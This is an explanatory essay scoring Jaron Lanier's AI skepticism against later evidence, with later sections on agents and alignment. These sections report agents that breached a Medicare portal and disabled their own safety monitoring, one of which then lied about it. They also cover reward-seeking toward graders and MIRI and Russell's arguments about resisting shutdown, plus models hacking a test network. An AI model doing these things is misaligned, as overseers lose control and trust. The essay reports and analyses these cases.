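# How well Jaron Lanier's skepticism about AI has held up since 2020

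## What Lanier claimed, who disagreed, and how the claims can be scored

Jaron Lanier (born 1960) is an American computer scientist, musician and author who has argued since 2000 that people in his own field misdescribe the machines they build. As UnHerd tells his career, he enrolled at New Mexico State University at 13, joined the games company Atari at 23 and developed early virtual-reality headsets and gloves in the 1980s. He founded VPL Research, the first company to sell such equipment, and usually gets the credit for the term "virtual reality". He is no outsider to AI either: he was chief scientist of a company whose purchase took Google into face recognition. Since 2006 he has worked at Microsoft, where his title is Prime Unifying Scientist in the Office of the Chief Technology Officer. (The initials spell "octopus", an animal whose cognition he used to study.)

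Lanier's employer, Microsoft, sells AI products and has invested heavily in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, so it has a financial stake in how the public and the courts come to see AI. Lanier says Microsoft has agreed to let him speak his mind, and even encourages him to criticize it, as long as he makes clear that he does not speak for the company. He described the agreement in a StarTalk podcast conversation that Pangambam S (2026) transcribed as *There Is No AI Really (It's Just People)*. Lanier has campaigned for paying people for training data, which would cost Microsoft money, but his view of AI as "a tool, not a creature" suits a company that sells AI tools. Asked about his work in April 2025, in The Creative Process' *AI, Virtual Reality & Dawn of the New Everything*, he called payment a win for both sides and said that anyone who sees an inherent conflict between tech companies and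 the people who supply data is making a logical error.

### Three texts, 2000 to 2023

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), published in the online magazine Edge, Lanier attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". Its believers held that information processing is the best way to understand reality, that people are nothing more than patterns of information, and that computers will soon overtake us and transform life on Earth, perhaps around 2020. Lanier's technical objection was that they confuse ideal computers with real ones. He argued that hardware gets cheaper and faster exponentially (Moore's Law) but software stays "brittle", so he didn't expect a superhuman machine engineer. His moral objection was that calling a machine autonomous lets people avoid responsibility for what they do with it.

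After Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk warned that AI might threaten human existence, Lanier replied in *The Myth of AI* (2014), also on Edge, that enthusiasts and alarmists share a myth with religious roots. He praised techniques such as pattern recognition and machine translation but blamed the myth for cycles of hype and collapsed funding, for people's deference to recommendation algorithms that nobody can check against a baseline, and for the failure to pay translators for the examples that translation software needs every day. He argued that the danger of killer drones lies almost entirely in the weapon rather than in whatever steers it.

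The last of the three needs some background, because Lanier wrote it less than five months after ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a type of neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable values called parameters, and a large language model has a very large number of them. Developers train the model on an enormous body of human writing by having it repeatedly predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more probable. A network that gets good enough at this can also write essays, translate and program. Most models then go through further training, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come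 from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs.

In *There Is No A.I.* (The New Yorker, April 2023), Lanier compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to a version of Wikipedia with much more data, mashed together by statistics. He argued that the most accurate way to understand such systems is as "an innovative form of social collaboration" among the people who supplied the text and pictures. Societies that see them this way, he claimed, will manage them better than those that believe they have created a new mind. On this basis he proposed data dignity, under which people whose data makes a digital service work would get credit for it and, in some versions, pay.

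Lanier's account of how language models work is rather loose. He calls a model a "gargantuan tabulation" of how words coincide, but training produces parameters, not a table of words, and nobody can tell from them what effect each sentence had. He also leaves out reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts. People still take part in that process by designing the tests and rating many of the answers, but the Wikipedia comparison fits the first stage of training much better than the later stages.

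### What stayed the same and what moved

Lanier stresses human responsibility in all three texts. "There is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility," he wrote in 2000. In 2023 his example was the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-path-correction feature worked against the pilots and caused two fatal crashes. He blamed the way Boeing had sold, documented and taught the feature, and he expects AI disasters to happen in a similar way, with people failing to explain a machine to other people. He also still criticizes Alan Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by correspondence. He argues that a computer can pass because it has become more like a person or because the person has become more like a computer. He made this point in 2000 about Americans who borrow money they don't need to get a better score from credit-rating software,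 and again about social media users in The Creative Process interview.

Lanier has nearly reversed his view of AI as engineering. In 2000 he wrote that AI rested on "an intellectual mistake" and kept producing badly designed software, such as the Microsoft Word feature that guesses what the user meant to type. In 2023 he hoped that AI would fix bad software. He wrote in The New Yorker that many of the uses he liked depend on computers becoming less rigid. He imagined that the person at a doctor's front desk would no longer struggle miserably with inflexible software, and that a website could rearrange itself for a color-blind visitor. He does not mention his earlier criticism in that article.

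Lanier has also changed his view of the danger. In 2000 he considered the ways tiny self-copying robots might take over and concluded that people would stay in control in every case. In 2014 he called worry about autonomous algorithms a "massive misdirection". By 2023 he thought it "not unreasonable" to fear extinction, but the causes he finds plausible still involve people: manipulation, mass confusion, or a malevolent person with a powerful tool. That spring he told The Guardian that the more likely end is that "we die through insanity, essentially", a remark Landymore reported in *VR Pioneer Warns That AI Could Drive Us All Insane*. He now accepts a danger about as large as the one his opponents describe, but disagrees with them about its source.

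Lanier still held this position in 2026. His website lists an April 2025 piece in Nature, "The dangerous fantasies driving the quest for super-intelligent AI", which, judging by its title, seems to be part of the same campaign. On StarTalk in 2026, he again presented AI as a collaboration of people. In *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, the columnist Marie Boran (2026) reports that he again compared a language model to Wikipedia, except that the model's contributors are less visible and did not really volunteer.

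His arguments have shifted, however. He now says more explicitly that his description of AI is optional. In December 2025, in Beauty at Work's *The Promise and Peril of AI*, he likened AI to the optical illusion that shows two different objects depending on which part the viewer takes as background. He said there is "no absolute truth to one or the other", so he argues from the benefits of seeing the people behind AI. He also now emphasizes safety and quality more than fairness. He argues that if a system could trace which human sources an output relied on, the trace would provide a second check, like the code a bank sends to a customer's phone. Someone might disguise a request for bomb instructions as a cake recipe, but a bomb manual would still show up among the sources. He told The Creative Process that he stresses safety and quality because progress there seems easier than reinventing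 all of digital society. The same idea appears in the summary of *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*, his May 2026 conversation with the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies.

### The people he argued against

Lanier has had two sets of opponents. One consists of forecasters of a technological "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to follow. The best known is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose work includes early text-recognition software, synthesizers and devices for the blind, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). Kurzweil's central claim is that computing improves exponentially, so machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He also predicts that by about 2045 people will have merged with these machines and enormously multiplied their intelligence.

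The other set consists of researchers who fear that people will lose control of AI. They work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, argues that a capable machine will pursue even a badly specified objective, and will resist being switched off because that would keep it from achieving the objective. His remedy is to build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, holds that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would acquire goals nobody chose and would very probably kill everyone. It wants governments to stop developers from building such systems until someone knows how to make them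 safe.

These arguments bear most directly on agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. An agent is now usually a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Even Newport, a skeptic about superintelligence, describes agents in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* as a common technology that millions of software developers use every day.

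Lanier tends to treat the two camps as one culture. In 2014 he described the fear of AI as a "spasm" that the enthusiasts' mythology had provoked. Some history supports this view. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, which aimed to hasten the technology that MIRI now wants to halt. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, notes that Yudkowsky's hopes for humanity include perfect health and immortality, which closely resemble Kurzweil's.

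Kurzweil's and Russell's claims differ despite their shared origins. Kurzweil predicts a timetable, while Russell makes a conditional argument about objectives that needs no date and takes no view on whether a machine is alive or conscious. Calling the whole conversation a religion does not answer Russell's argument. Lanier was milder when he discussed alignment by name in The New Yorker. He credited the field with "much good" but complained that its safeguards turn into a game, like trying to outwit a sneaky genie.

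### Forecasts, classifications and proposals

Lanier's claims need different tests. In 2000 he himself asked readers to judge his argument about real computers separately from his philosophical views.

Some of what he wrote is forecasting. With a date or a condition attached, a forecast can hold up, fail, come out mixed or remain open. These are the main ones, with their hedges left in:

- Computers will not become "semi-autonomous, superintelligent, virtuoso engineers", *if* the last half century of progress in software is a guide to the next (2000, which puts the horizon at about 2050).
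- Moore's Law will not outrun the troubles of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements" (2000, no date).
- If Moore's Law lasts another twenty or thirty years and software stays mediocre, keeping computers running will absorb the efforts of almost every living person, "a planet of helpdesks" (2000, so between 2020 and 2030).
- A program will "certainly" win the cash prize in the annual Turing test contest "in the coming years" (2000).
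- No AI algorithm is good enough to run a swarm of killer drones "for the time being" (2014).

Because of its escape clauses, the sentence about Moore's Law may be impossible to refute if read literally. Almost any breakthrough could count as an unforeseen intellectual achievement, and the deep neural networks of the 2010s are an obvious candidate. Yet nobody who read the essay in 2000 would have expected such a breakthrough within twenty years. A fair score considers both what a forecast literally said and what it led readers to expect, and is mixed when the literal claim holds up but the expectation does not.

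Lanier also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can grade him the way forecasting tournaments grade their entrants. He wrote "certainly" only once, about a program winning the Turing test. He had already declared such a win uninformative because, in his view, the judges might have grown dumber.

The claims of Lanier's opponents should be scored the same way. Kurzweil deserves credit for giving dates, because his predictions can be proved wrong once those dates pass. MIRI's forecast of extinction depends on someone building superhuman AI first, so it cannot be scored until that happens. The world's survival so far is not evidence against that forecast or for Lanier's view.

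"A tool, not a creature" is a different sort of claim because it is a classification. Lanier says "we can't be sure" and does not call people who classify AI differently wrong, so the claim has to be judged by whether the label helps people build or govern the technology. As some evidence that it does, he said in Beauty at Work that he tells Microsoft's customers to ask the model what has worked for other people instead of consulting it as an oracle, and that they get clearer answers. He also thinks the label would help undergraduates who despair of ever being needed. Both claims are testable, but so far they rest on his word. If engineers foresee a system's failures better when they model it as something that pursues goals, that counts in favor of the rival description, whatever the system really is. The most useful label might also depend on the task, since one that works best for writing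 prompts could work poorly for securing a computer network.

Finally, data dignity is a proposal rather than a factual claim, so we can check whether anyone has adopted it and whether Lanier's reasons for it are sound. These questions can have different answers. A company that pays a publisher to end a lawsuit has adopted part of the idea without accepting his argument for it, and a sound argument may not persuade anyone who would have to pay.

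## Has software stayed brittle?

Lanier's forecasts about software rest on one engineering complaint, that it "breaks before it bends". A bridge with a loose bolt usually still carries traffic, but a program with one wrong character may not run at all. In 2000 he called this brittleness, and in his 2006 Cato Unbound essay, *The Gory Antigora*, he contrasted software with DNA. A small change to DNA usually has a small effect or none, so evolution can build on the changes that help, whereas a small change to a program too often causes a crash from which nobody learns anything.

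### Why faster hardware wasn't supposed to help

In 2000, the computing speed a given sum could buy was doubling about every 18 months. Lanier argued that the work grows too. Many problems take much more than twice as long to solve when they double in size. For example, a program that compares every file with every other makes about four times as many comparisons when the number of files doubles. Parts of a computer also improve at different rates, and the slower parts limit the rest. Lanier's program for indexing the files on his laptop took about an hour in 1990. In 2000 it ran overnight on a far faster machine, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks.

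Large programs also accumulate old code that different people wrote for different purposes, and the pieces conflict in small ways. Programmers on a deadline make this worse because they don't have time to tidy up for whoever comes next. Once other software depends on a piece of code, that code becomes very hard to replace, which Lanier calls lock-in.

Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped that a neural network running on an old operating system would grow until it could rewrite the system underneath it. Lanier replied that in every known example, a layer that can change fast can't change very much. Germs, for example, quickly evolve resistance to a drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

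This was the reasoning behind his forecast about "virtuoso engineers". He was blunter in interviews. The reporter for Bohemian's *Jaron Lanier* paraphrased him as holding that code can't keep up with processing power and never will. Sky Lemon (2003), in *Interview with Jaron Lanier on "Phenotropic" Development*, quoted a forecast with a number in it: without a different way of making software, nobody would write programs bigger than about 10 million lines. That one failed quickly. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system he often complains about, passed 10 million lines before 2010 and is now about four times that size, and people wrote nearly all of it in the old way. (A defender could say that much of it consists of drivers for separate devices, so it isn't really one program.)

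Lanier said what would change his mind. In 2006 he called the nature of software the "wild card" and said that if someone got rid of brittleness, a very fast takeoff that left most people without work would become possible or even normal. He also warned readers not to believe every computer scientist who claimed to have done it. More than his record as a forecaster was at stake, since in 2000 he had called the maddening qualities of computers "the best insurance our species has for long term survival".

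### Kurzweil's reply, and his dates

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, denied that complex software has to be brittle. He pointed to programs that land aircraft and monitor critically ill patients with few breakdowns. He also argued that software productivity was growing exponentially, doubling about every six years, though more slowly than hardware. His best point was that neural networks and similar pattern-recognition methods organize themselves from data, so a system can become more complex "without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logical systems". He wrote this about a decade before deep neural networks became the dominant method for image recognition.

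Kurzweil also corrected the dates. Lanier had described his opponents as expecting a transformation in about 2020, but Kurzweil's position was that $1,000 of hardware would match the human brain by 2020, that the software would follow around 2030, and that machine intelligence would come to dominate in perhaps 2040 or 2050. The lack of a transformation in 2020 therefore doesn't contradict Kurzweil's forecast.

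Kurzweil's hardware date was wrong by his own estimate. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he put the brain's capacity at about 20 million billion calculations per second. A $700 graphics card in 2020 fell short of that by a factor of roughly a hundred or more, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Nobody really knows how much computation a brain does. His software date is still open, and it looks much more plausible in 2026 than in 2020.

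Kurzweil was less accurate about the method. He expected the key knowledge to come from reverse-engineering the brain, region by region, though he allowed for other ways. Developers built today's models mainly by training networks on human writing. This fits Lanier's later view fairly well, since they had lacked a huge record of what people had said rather than a map of their neurons.

### Was deep learning an "unforeseen intellectual achievement"?

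Lanier's forecast about Moore's Law made an exception for "unforeseen intellectual achievements", but in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) he denied that fundamental intellectual achievement is inexorably speeding up.

The obvious candidates are deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, and the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Each layer of a transformer calculates how much each word in a passage should affect the network's representation of every other word. It does this for all the words at once during training, so developers can spread the work over thousands of chips.

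The transformer fits the exception well, because it had not been invented in 2000. Neural networks fit it badly, since researchers had known the basic method of training them since the 1980s and Lanier named them in the manifesto as an object of his colleagues' false hopes. They became useful largely through scaling, which means using more computing power, data and parameters.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) measured the effect and found that a model's prediction error *L* falls as a power of the computing power *C* used to train it, roughly *L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05). Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the error by only about 11%. Lanier had this sort of steep requirement in mind, and developers met it by buying far more chips instead of waiting for each chip to improve. The extra chips were worth buying because small drops in prediction error brought large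 gains in what the models could do.

Lanier was right that faster hardware needed new ideas before it produced results, and his exception clause keeps his claim from being literally refuted. But the expectation he created was wrong. Once researchers had those ideas, pouring computing power into a neural network, the strategy he made fun of, worked far better than he had led readers to expect.

### The software he asked for

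In *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me*, Lanier (2003) blamed software's brittleness on protocols, the exact rules that two pieces of software must both follow to communicate. He proposed an alternative called "phenotropics", in which the parts of a program would recognize each other approximately, the way a camera program recognizes a face. Such software would be "an ever better guesser instead of a perfect decoder". It would predict its next input, use its mistakes to improve the next prediction, and tolerate constant small errors.

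That is quite close to how developers train a language model. In 2000 Lanier complained that software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics", and statistical software has since arrived. He deserves credit for the diagnosis, particularly because he called the idea speculative and said the experiment would take years.

Lanier hoped that pattern recognition would replace protocols inside the computer, but language models still run on top of the same operating systems. Many agents work by typing into a command line, the feature of UNIX that he said in 2006 he disliked. The code they write is as brittle as code written by people. The closest thing to phenotropics is probably an agent that uses a website by looking at the screen and clicking, since he imagined modules whose interfaces either a person or another module could operate.

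The brittle layer has even turned out to be useful. When code fails outright, an agent can clearly tell that something is wrong, read the error message, and try again within seconds. Because it can guess again so quickly, it gets good feedback from crashes from which Lanier's human observers learned nothing.

### What agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of progress here. It times human experts on a set of software tasks and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent is expected to complete half the time.

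*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, reported that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes and that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. This finding bears directly on Lanier's argument, because an agent that recovers from a mistake can keep working where older software would have failed.

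Growth then sped up. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported time horizons of about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In January Cotra had guessed 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. METR had nearly run out of hard enough tasks by then, so the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which gives the doubling time in the original plot as four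 months.

The trend in METR's time horizons seems solid, but the individual values don't. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those human times could shift a given horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. It found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the AIs than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, which if anything makes the later gains more impressive.

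Real work is messier than a test, which is a harder problem with using the curve against Lanier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

Still, even the discounted record would have been extraordinary in 2000. When Lanier wrote the manifesto that year, no program could respond to a request in ordinary English by writing, running and fixing a piece of software that would take a person an hour to produce.

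Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is harder to dismiss. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the achievement was in the engineering. A proof checker rejects a proof if a single step does not follow, so this is about as unforgiving as software gets, yet the agents wrote a very large proof that passed.

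Lanier also doubted that computers would ever design their own successors. He wrote that people had given "absolutely no evidence" of being able to write software that would start such a process. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and the assessors tentatively credited AI with 80% of the speedup. Their estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. In an earlier evaluation, METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the models in the assessment, was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

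These agents are already "semi-autonomous," and they are "virtuoso" at some tasks with checkable results. Lanier's forecast runs to about 2050 and applies only if software progresses as it did before 2000. It hasn't, so the forecast cannot strictly fail yet, but it has turned out to be a poor guide to what to expect.

### Errors without a crash

Some evidence for Lanier's view concerns consistency. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues added one irrelevant clause to school arithmetic problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis picked were smaller than average. The tested models' scores fell by up to 65%.

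Those models are long out of date, so the size of the drop can't be used to judge current ones. But a stray remark that turns a right answer into a wrong one is a small change with a large effect, which is what Lanier means by brittleness, even though the system as a whole keeps running.

Such errors matter more over a long task. If an agent got each step right 99% of the time and never noticed a mistake, it would complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time (0.99^100). Agents do better than this because they catch many of their errors, most easily when a test or proof checker reveals them.

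AI models do less well when nothing points out their errors. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that top its index of AI capabilities. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports, although newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

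These failures are harder to notice than a crash. Everyone can see when a program has stopped, but a weak research report can arrive on time and read well while leaving out the main point, so someone competent has to read it closely to find the problem. Lanier wanted less brittle software, and for most purposes it is an improvement, but it shifts people's work from repairing breakdowns to checking results.

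This affects how to score his forecast of a "planet of helpdesks". In 2006 he connected the idea to actual help desks, saying that brittle software would keep the world needing the ones in India and paying them well. People still lose many unpaid hours to updates and passwords, but nothing suggests that nearly everyone will be maintaining computers by 2030. If a milder version of the forecast comes true, it will probably be because so many people spend their days reviewing AI output.

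### Mash-ups and new mathematics

When Lanier compared language models to a mashed-up Wikipedia, he also wrote in The New Yorker that they "are only as good as their inputs". For example, he said a model could write an essay much more easily than an interactive virtual world, because few virtual worlds existed for it to learn from.

Mathematics is a good test because the solution to an open problem is by definition not in the training text. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023), published eight months after Lanier's article, describes an early case, Google DeepMind's FunSearch. In this system, a language model proposed short programs, an automatic evaluator scored their output, and the model used the best programs to write new ones. FunSearch was applied to the cap set problem, which asks how many points of a grid one can choose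 without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, compared with 496 in the largest set previously known.

Reinforcement learning helps explain how a model can go beyond its sources. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at a problem, and an automatic checker accepts two of them, scoring those 1 and the rest 0. The average score is 2/16, or 1/8. In a common version of the method, each attempt's weight is its score minus this average, so accepted attempts get 1 − 1/8 = 7/8 and rejected ones get 0 − 1/8 = −1/8. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the positively weighted attempts more likely and the others less likely. Over many rounds and problems, the model can come to rely on methods that were rare in the training text or missing from it, because the checker supplied information about what works that no author had written down.

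Lanier could have known this in 2023. In 2017, Google's DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go using only the rules and no human games. It then beat, by 100 games to 0, the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

The best reply on Lanier's side is that this training still depends on human work. In the arithmetic above, if the checker rejects all 16 attempts, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. It must already be able to succeed occasionally before such training can begin, and for language models that ability comes from human writing. People also posed the problems, developed most of the techniques and built the proof checkers. A new proof may combine a method from one field with a result from another. This is what Lanier meant by "previously hidden concordances between human creations", though human mathematicians often work this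 way too.

This is a reasonable account of where the ability came from, and it supports his case for giving people credit. But it doesn't justify treating "only as good as their inputs" as a limit on what models can do. If mashing up old programs can beat the best construction mathematicians had found, calling the result a "mash-up" doesn't help anyone predict what a model will be unable to do.

The limit holds up better where answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. In such work, models still depend much more on human examples and ratings, which gives developers a reason to pay for more of both.

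## Is AI a tool or an agent, and where does the danger lie?

Agents that can program for hours without supervision are a new challenge to Lanier's claim in 2000 that machine autonomy is no different from "the abdication of human responsibility". He meant that a program has only the authority people give it. If a bank lets software decide who gets a loan, calling the software autonomous gives the bank an excuse but doesn't change how the software works.

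In 2014 Lanier applied the idea to weapons. He imagined that someone had found a way to 3-D print cheap assassination drones. Teenagers or terrorists might send them out to kill people at random, or an AI system might take over the printers and do the same. Lanier argued that it makes no difference who or what controls the drones, because the harm comes from the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world. Even a random process would be a problem if it controlled enough drones. He wanted society to work out how to stop people from doing harm with such devices, and thought technologists talked about rogue algorithms to avoid that political question.

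By 2023 Lanier was arguing mainly about the effects of calling AI a tool or an agent. He didn't consider AI harmless just because he called it a tool, and he told UnHerd that he was "not anti-doomist". But he asked how people who saw AI as an alien entity could choose regulations for it, or even define the harm it might do. This was why he didn't sign that year's open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He thinks that if people see AI as a mash-up of human work, they can look for faults in the data, the sales pitch or the users' training, and fix them.

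Lanier has academic allies. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, group large models with writing, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail, and they argue that a language model condenses text in a similar way. They accept that artificial agents are possible in principle, but wrote in March 2025 that language models were no more agents than library card catalogs. That comparison dated quickly, because developers were already connecting models to tools and training them on the results of their actions.

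### The replies of 2014

Russell answered Lanier on Edge, and MIRI answered on its own website in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*.

MIRI gives the example of a superhuman machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. More computers would produce more digits, so the machine has a reason to acquire them. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because with a different goal it would calculate fewer digits. People threaten the calculation because they can disrupt it, for example by building a rival AI. MIRI argues that the same reasoning applies to almost any goal, however harmless the goal sounds.

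Russell was concerned about objectives that leave something out. If a system controls *n* quantities but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose it has ten units of water to divide between cooling a data center (*x*) and supplying a town (*y*), so that *x* + *y* = 10, and its objective is to maximize *x*. It will choose *x* = 10 and *y* = 0 because the objective omits the town's supply, and this requires no hostility toward the town.

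Both arguments require only a system that is good at finding actions that serve an objective, whether or not it is conscious or alive. A chess program feels nothing about winning, but its opponent can safely predict that it will take an undefended queen. Lanier can still dispute whether real AI systems have objectives stable enough for this reasoning to apply, and that is a much better objection than the comparison with religion.

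MIRI also replied briefly to the drone argument, comparing it to saying that humans rule the planet because of our actuators rather than our intelligence. MIRI's example of software that people had come to regret was less helpful to its case. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes, faster than anyone could react. But the software wasn't pursuing a goal of its own. Staff had failed to update one of the firm's eight servers, the same sort of ordinary human failure that Lanier saw in the 737 MAX.

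MIRI did worse on dates. It cited a survey in which the most-cited living AI scientists gave a median 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. MIRI put more probability on later years than they did, and expected the greatest risks to be several decades away. The forecast could still prove right, but after the last few years it looks too slow. It also doesn't fit well with Lanier's picture of his opponents as prophets of the end times, since MIRI expected human-level AI later than the mainstream of the field did.

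### Does it matter what steers the drone?

Lanier's thought experiment is flawed because he stipulated that the teenagers and the AI do exactly the same thing, which guarantees that it makes no difference which of them is in charge. The important question for policy is whether a better algorithm can do more harm with the same equipment.

The UK AI Security Institute ran roughly that experiment and reported it in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). It built and hardened a simulated company network, with no deliberate way to break in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it. Both Astra models compromised it without help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Since the network was the same for all three models, the difference in results came from the algorithm.

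The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another outside evaluation, found a smaller gap between the models on separate exercises. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was hardly any better at evasion (52% versus 51%) and had no success against fully hardened targets.

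Still, Lanier's remedy would help little here. A government might restrict killer drones, but the "actuator" in a cyberattack is a computer with an internet connection. Lanier could reply that a person usually still has to order the attack, but many more people can do that when the skill costs a few hundred dollars.

### Agents that overstepped

Some incidents are harder to reconcile with Lanier's view because nobody seems to have ordered them. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June, one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government did not hear of it until September, and the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia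 plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

A few days later OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that the company had no satisfying explanation.

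Lanier's view accounts for part of this, since people gave the agents their access and let about three months pass before the Australian government found out. But over-persistence isn't very reassuring, because it is what Russell warned about. Even without malice, a system can keep pursuing an objective and treat whatever the objective leaves out as unimportant.

The incidents are much weaker evidence for MIRI's forecast of extinction. They show agents exceeding their authority on a small scale, but not that a more capable system would seize resources or successfully resist being switched off. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) interviewed one skeptic who remains unconvinced despite the incidents.

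They do undermine the equation Lanier drew in 2000. He is right that companies may use "the AI did it" as an excuse, but we can reject the excuse and still agree that the AI did it. The law can hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite even though the dog acted on its own. In the same way, we can hold OpenAI responsible for the result when its agent chooses a step nobody asked for.

### Does a model want anything?

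In 2023 Lanier wrote in The New Yorker that a large model has "no definite representation" of what it "wants", and no label for when it is doing something like manipulating a person. He compared its interior to a giant ocean of jello. He also argued that making it state its intentions would require a second black box to interpret the first, and so on forever.

Lanier was right that developers don't write a goal into a model where anyone can read it. Training can even produce a different goal from the one they intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

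Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues, tests whether language models learn to do whatever earns a high score from the grader, which scores their attempts in training, rather than what people intended. The two kinds of model are hard to tell apart because they behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. The researchers therefore took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training, and trained each further on invented documents. These taught it that the grader favored one behavior and that users or developers favored another. When the researchers counted how often each version chose each behavior, later versions chose the one the grader favored more often than earlier versions did.

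This result is about behavior, so it doesn't show where in the network a goal might be, or that "goal" is the only good word for it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* accepts that there are signs of motivations like reward-seeking but argues that several similar ones are at least about as plausible. Even so, the models' behavior depended on what they had learned about the grader, increasingly so as training went on. Someone who thinks of a model as pursuing high scores would have predicted that, while someone who thinks of it as a mashed-up Wikipedia probably wouldn't have.

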